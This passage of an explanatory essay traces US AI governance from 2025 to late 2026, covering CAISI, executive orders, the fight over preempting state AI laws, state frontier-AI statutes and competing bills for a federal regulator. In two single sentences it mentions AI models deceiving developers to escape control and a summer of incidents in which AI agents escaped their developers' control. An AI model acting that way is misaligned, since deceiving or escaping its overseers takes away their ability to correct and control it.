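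Revoking Biden's order did not abolish AISI, because the order itself had not created it. A testing taskforce that AISI had formed with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and others also survived. The taskforce was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists its tasks, and many of them were familiar:

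| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST | NIST |
| Access to companies' models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Risks | A broad range of safety risks | "Demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| Foreign AI | Cooperation with allied institutes | Assessing adversaries' systems, including for backdoors |
| Foreign regulation | Work with allies on common approaches | Guarding American companies against "burdensome" rules |
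| Power to block a release | None | None |

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvão (2025), who had studied the failed bills, instead saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition with other countries.

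Carson is right about the daily work, since staff in the same agency would still test models that companies chose to share, but Carvão is right about what the administration wanted from that work. Lutnick said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although AISI had never issued binding standards. Biden's first director of the institute, Elizabeth Kelly, had also stressed labels that help people tell synthetic content from real, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. Lutnick did not list that task. Like the institute before it, the renamed centre had no legal power to demand a model from a company or block a release.

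### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had asked for. The plan gave CAISI a larger role than the January orders might have suggested. The centre would work with developers to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also look for backdoors in foreign systems and study whether Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

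Like Biden, Trump divided the rest among existing agencies. NIST would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where companies could share information about AI security threats. The plan also asked the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden and make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. This was a more assertive approach to an independent agency than Biden's, which had been limited to encouragement. Trump had fired two of the FTC's commissioners four months earlier.

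The plan also opposed sending federal AI money to states with "burdensome" AI regulations. Agencies with discretionary AI funds would consider a state's rules and limit its funding if those rules might make the money less effective. The administration said it did not want to interfere with prudent state laws, but did not explain how it would distinguish them from burdensome ones. Trump returned to the idea of limiting states' funding in Executive Order 14365 in December. The plan proposed no licence for AI models and no new regulator. In June, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had found that no federal law gave any agency broad authority over AI, and that was still true at the end of the year.

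### The arrangement under pressure in 2026

Officials still had coercive powers from laws written for other purposes. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The threat apparently involved Title I of the act, and Rozenshtein considered it far more coercive than the reporting duty Republicans had called overreach. He thought it legally uncertain whether the government could force the company to drop its contractual restrictions or retrain its model, but noted that a threat can work even if the government never wins in court.

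On 2 June, Trump took a gentler approach with the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). He told the Treasury, the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", whom officials would help to choose. NIST, which had been central to Biden's system, would only be consulted on the scheme's design.

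Trump also ruled out reading the scheme as a licence. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a major developer could refuse to take part, that officials might define the covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days might not be long enough to find the dangers. Trump also provided no new money for the work.

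The government's actions that summer were hard to reconcile with the disclaimer. It used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw models. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required the company to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI released a model in stages under government pressure. The voluntary scheme could not have compelled either company to take these steps. The law firm Haug Partners thought the June order might mark a shift from the administration's earlier laissez-faire policy.

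Some lawyers called the result licensing in practice. Under export-control law, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends certain technology abroad or, in some cases, shares it with foreigners inside the United States. Officials can refuse the licence. An AI company usually serves customers in many countries through the same online service, so a restriction on foreign access can disrupt its whole business. Once the government has forced one developer to withdraw a model because of the model's capabilities, others have good reason to ask for approval before they release theirs, even if no rule requires it.

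Still, this was very different from the licence Altman or the two senators had proposed. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, and do not give officials general authority over whether an American company may train a model or sell it to Americans. Officials can apply them to one company and leave a rival with a similar model unrestricted. A licensing statute would have defined in advance which developers had to apply. It could also have set the tests, a deadline for the decision and the grounds for refusal, though the 2023 framework did not specify most of these.

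A company refused a licence under such a statute could normally challenge the decision in court. Export-control decisions are harder to contest because Congress has exempted them from most of the law that lets companies challenge other regulators. The June order offered developers little more certainty, since the tests for deciding which models it covered were classified and officials would share the results only "as appropriate".

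## The fight over blocking state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans proposed a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected it three weeks before Trump's AI Action Plan proposed a much weaker measure, limiting funds to states with burdensome AI rules. When Congress overrides state laws, which is called preemption, it usually sets a national rule in their place. The moratorium contained no national rule, so states would have stopped regulating AI without a federal agency taking over.

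The dispute also affected the chances of getting a federal regulator later. AI companies wanted relief from state laws, and only Congress could reliably provide it, so members who wanted a regulator could offer preemption in exchange for companies accepting one. If Congress granted ten years of preemption without getting anything in return, companies would have much less reason to accept a regulator. Negotiators tried to trade preemption for a regulator in 2026.

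### From a ban to a funding condition

The House passed its version on 22 May 2025, by 215 votes to 214, as part of the Republicans' budget bill. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have enforced criminal laws and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The ban was much broader than the licensing debate, since "automated decision systems" included hiring and lending software as well as frontier models.

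Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, while most other bills need sixty votes to end debate. Reconciliation bills have to obey the Byrd rule, which lets any senator object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy. Keeping the provision then takes sixty votes. A ban on enforcing state laws costs the Treasury almost nothing, so it was an obvious target for such an objection.

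In June Ted Cruz, whose committee handled this part of the bill, rewrote the ban as a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a federal fund of about $42 billion for extending high-speed internet. A state that kept enforcing its AI laws would lose this funding. Cruz later added $500 million in new money and said the condition applied only to states that took a share of it. But Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said on 25 June that the new text still held the whole $42 billion hostage, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from the Democratic side of the Senate Commerce Committee.

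Reconciliation also helps explain why the moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state laws it would have blocked. Safety standards for AI companies, or an agency to enforce them, would have faced the same objection under the Byrd rule, because neither is mainly about the budget. Even supporters who wanted a national framework could only promise to write one later.

### The five-year compromise and the vote

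Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had reason to worry because her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a shorter pause of five years, with exemptions for state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive practices, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Opponents thought companies could use that phrase against almost any of the exempt laws.

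Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and proposed an amendment with Cantwell to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment early on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against.

The margin overstates the opposition to the provision. Cruz himself voted to strike it, and after Blackburn withdrew her support, its other supporters had little to gain from voting for a provision that was going to fail. The 99 senators voted against suspending state laws while Congress had nothing to replace them with, not for federal regulation.

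### The case for and against preemption

Supporters argued that a developer sells the same model in every state and cannot sensibly build fifty versions. In an executive order that December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump likewise wrote that a patchwork of state regimes makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states were in effect regulating companies beyond their borders. Supporters also said a pause would give Congress time to write one national law. They had a precedent in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily barred states from taxing internet access. Opponents could have cited it too, because Congress kept extending the ban and eventually made it permanent.

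The opposition included people who rarely agree. The Senate Commerce Committee release listed 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, along with the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Some cared most about state efforts to protect children from harmful chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Cantwell stressed consumer protection, citing state laws on robocalls and self-driving cars. Many of the Republican governors objected on states' rights grounds, because they did not want Washington to forbid their legislatures to act.

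The supporters' point about conflicting rules is fair, and it would apply to any product sold nationally. Their point about time is weaker, because two years had already passed since Altman's first hearing, and state laws were among the few things pushing the industry to ask for a federal law. A pause would have removed that pressure for longer than a Senate term.

### Executive Order 14365

Republican leaders tried again in December 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reported what came next. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which pursued preemption without Congress. A president cannot override a state law by order, so Trump told federal agencies to look for grounds in the laws they already had:

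- The Justice Department would set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose some of their remaining BEAD money, as far as the law allowed.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
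- The FTC would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require a model to alter "truthful outputs".

The broadband condition that the Senate had struck out in July had thus returned in a weaker form. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the administration would not target child safety laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that a Republican Congress had already rejected the policy twice.

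Of these tasks, the FCC's came closest to federal regulation of AI developers, since a disclosure standard would bind companies as well as displace state rules. But Congress gave the commission authority over communications, which probably does not extend to AI models. The FCC had raised the possibility of preemption in a notice that September. A week after Trump's order, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 23 others filed objections (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). The commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, promised to open a proceeding but told a hearing that he was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported.

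Trump had also made the FCC's deadline depend on the Commerce Department's list. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted in late April that the list had been due on 11 March, and the department does not appear to have published it by then. The FTC's statement was due the same day. In such a statement, an agency only explains how it reads the law it enforces, and a judge can read that law differently.

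The Justice Department went furthest, joining a lawsuit in April 2026 that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado, the only state whose law Trump had singled out in the order. The law requires developers and users of algorithms to guard against discrimination in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. The department argued that such laws force models to produce false results, and it objected to an exemption for algorithms that promote diversity or redress historic discrimination.

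Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court rules on the company's request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reports that state legislators meanwhile took up a compromise bill that would drop the mandatory bias audits and delay the law until January 2027. The administration got some of what it wanted before any judge decided the case. But Colorado's law concerns particular uses of AI, so a federal victory there would not settle whether a state may regulate the developers of frontier models.

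### The White House's advice to Congress

Trump had also asked his advisers to propose a federal law, and in March 2026 they published their recommendations in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They advised against setting up "any new federal rulemaking body" for AI. They preferred to leave the work to the regulators that already know each sector, and to standards led by industry.

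The advisers would have let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, decide where data centres go, and set rules for their own use of AI. They would have barred states from regulating AI development, which the advisers considered inherently interstate and a matter of national security.

Together, these two recommendations would have left almost no one able to regulate AI development, as the moratorium would have. Montgomery had conceded in 2023 that no existing agency regulates the technology itself, and states could not have regulated its development either. The advisers wanted national security agencies to understand what frontier models can do and to plan for the dangers, in consultation with developers, but did not propose giving those agencies power over the developers.

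### What the states enacted

By then states had begun to pass their own AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 and added yearly independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first for any state. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The House's moratorium would have blocked them, though none requires a licence. New York makes large developers register,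 but developers in all three states can release a model without official approval.

### The bargain of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte, who had led the House task force on AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would bar states from enforcing laws on the development of AI models for three years. In return, it would impose federal duties on developers and, for the first time, give CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, its own statute, along with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

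The draft bill would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, issue a safety report before releasing a new frontier model, and report accidents to CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. These duties were close to those in California and New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than the states' because it did not require that anyone be harmed, but also narrower because it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control.

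CAISI's standards and guidelines would have been voluntary, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The bill itself imposed the binding duties, and developers would not have needed CAISI's permission to release a model, so CAISI would not have become a full regulator. The bill asked states to give up their power over AI development, and the federal government would have taken on roughly what the states were already doing.

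That was not enough for many Democrats. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism over preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some conservatives disliked federal preemption just as much, and Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter".

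On 23 July the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate, smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, described seven weeks from draft to introduction as fast for Congress on any subject. The new version would preempt fewer state laws and give the government an emergency power. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used in 2023, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

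Committees were more productive than in 2024, but getting bills to the House floor was still a problem. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September.

Outside Congress, advocates wanted more than the June draft had offered. After a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, ranging from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September. They wanted the government rather than companies to set binding safety standards, with mandatory independent audits, and states to remain free to go further. They did not ask for a new agency, but a week later Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a bill that would create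 a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

### Three proposals in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals that were competing for attention by early December. Each would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who does the testing and what a company needs before releasing a model.

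| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy |
| Regulator | In the Commerce Department | In the Commerce Department | In the Commerce Department, with new powers for CAISI |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
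| Before release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model | Government approval required | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Schiff's bill, introduced on 3 December, is a licensing law in the sense that Altman and the two senators used in 2023. Hashim and colleagues thought it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. Over the previous year, officials had used export controls to make a company withdraw a model.

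The SAFE AI Act's sponsors did not call their plan a licence, but in some ways it is stricter than one. Government staff would test models even before a company used them internally. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The plan supplies much of what the 2023 framework lacked, most importantly a standard that models must meet. It would also give a single cabinet secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will, the final say over whether a model is released.

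None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Jacobs called her bill "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). These members wanted a regulator but had given up preemption, which the industry wanted most from a federal law and which House Republicans had proposed eighteen months earlier without a regulator. Obernolte, who had co-written the June draft, was no longer a formal sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan said they were still talking. Maloy was the only Republican sponsor of any of the three.

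### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers by wide margins in November and will take control in January 2027. AI was a prominent issue but, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's campaign groups did poorly and those favouring stronger safety rules did well.

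The change matters most because Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor, so preemption on the terms proposed in 2025 has little chance of a vote. Cruz, who wrote the Senate moratorium as a committee chair, will lose his chairmanship. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that AI will top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

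All three proposals still have to be reintroduced, because pending bills expire when the old Congress ends on 3 January. Most legislation will still need sixty votes to end debate in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. His advisers opposed a new rulemaking body in March, but the administration has since become more demanding. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Trump might therefore accept a statute that confirms powers his officials already use, or reject one that limits them. Even if he signed the SAFE AI Act early in 2027, most of its measures would take effect 18 months later, in the second half of 2028.
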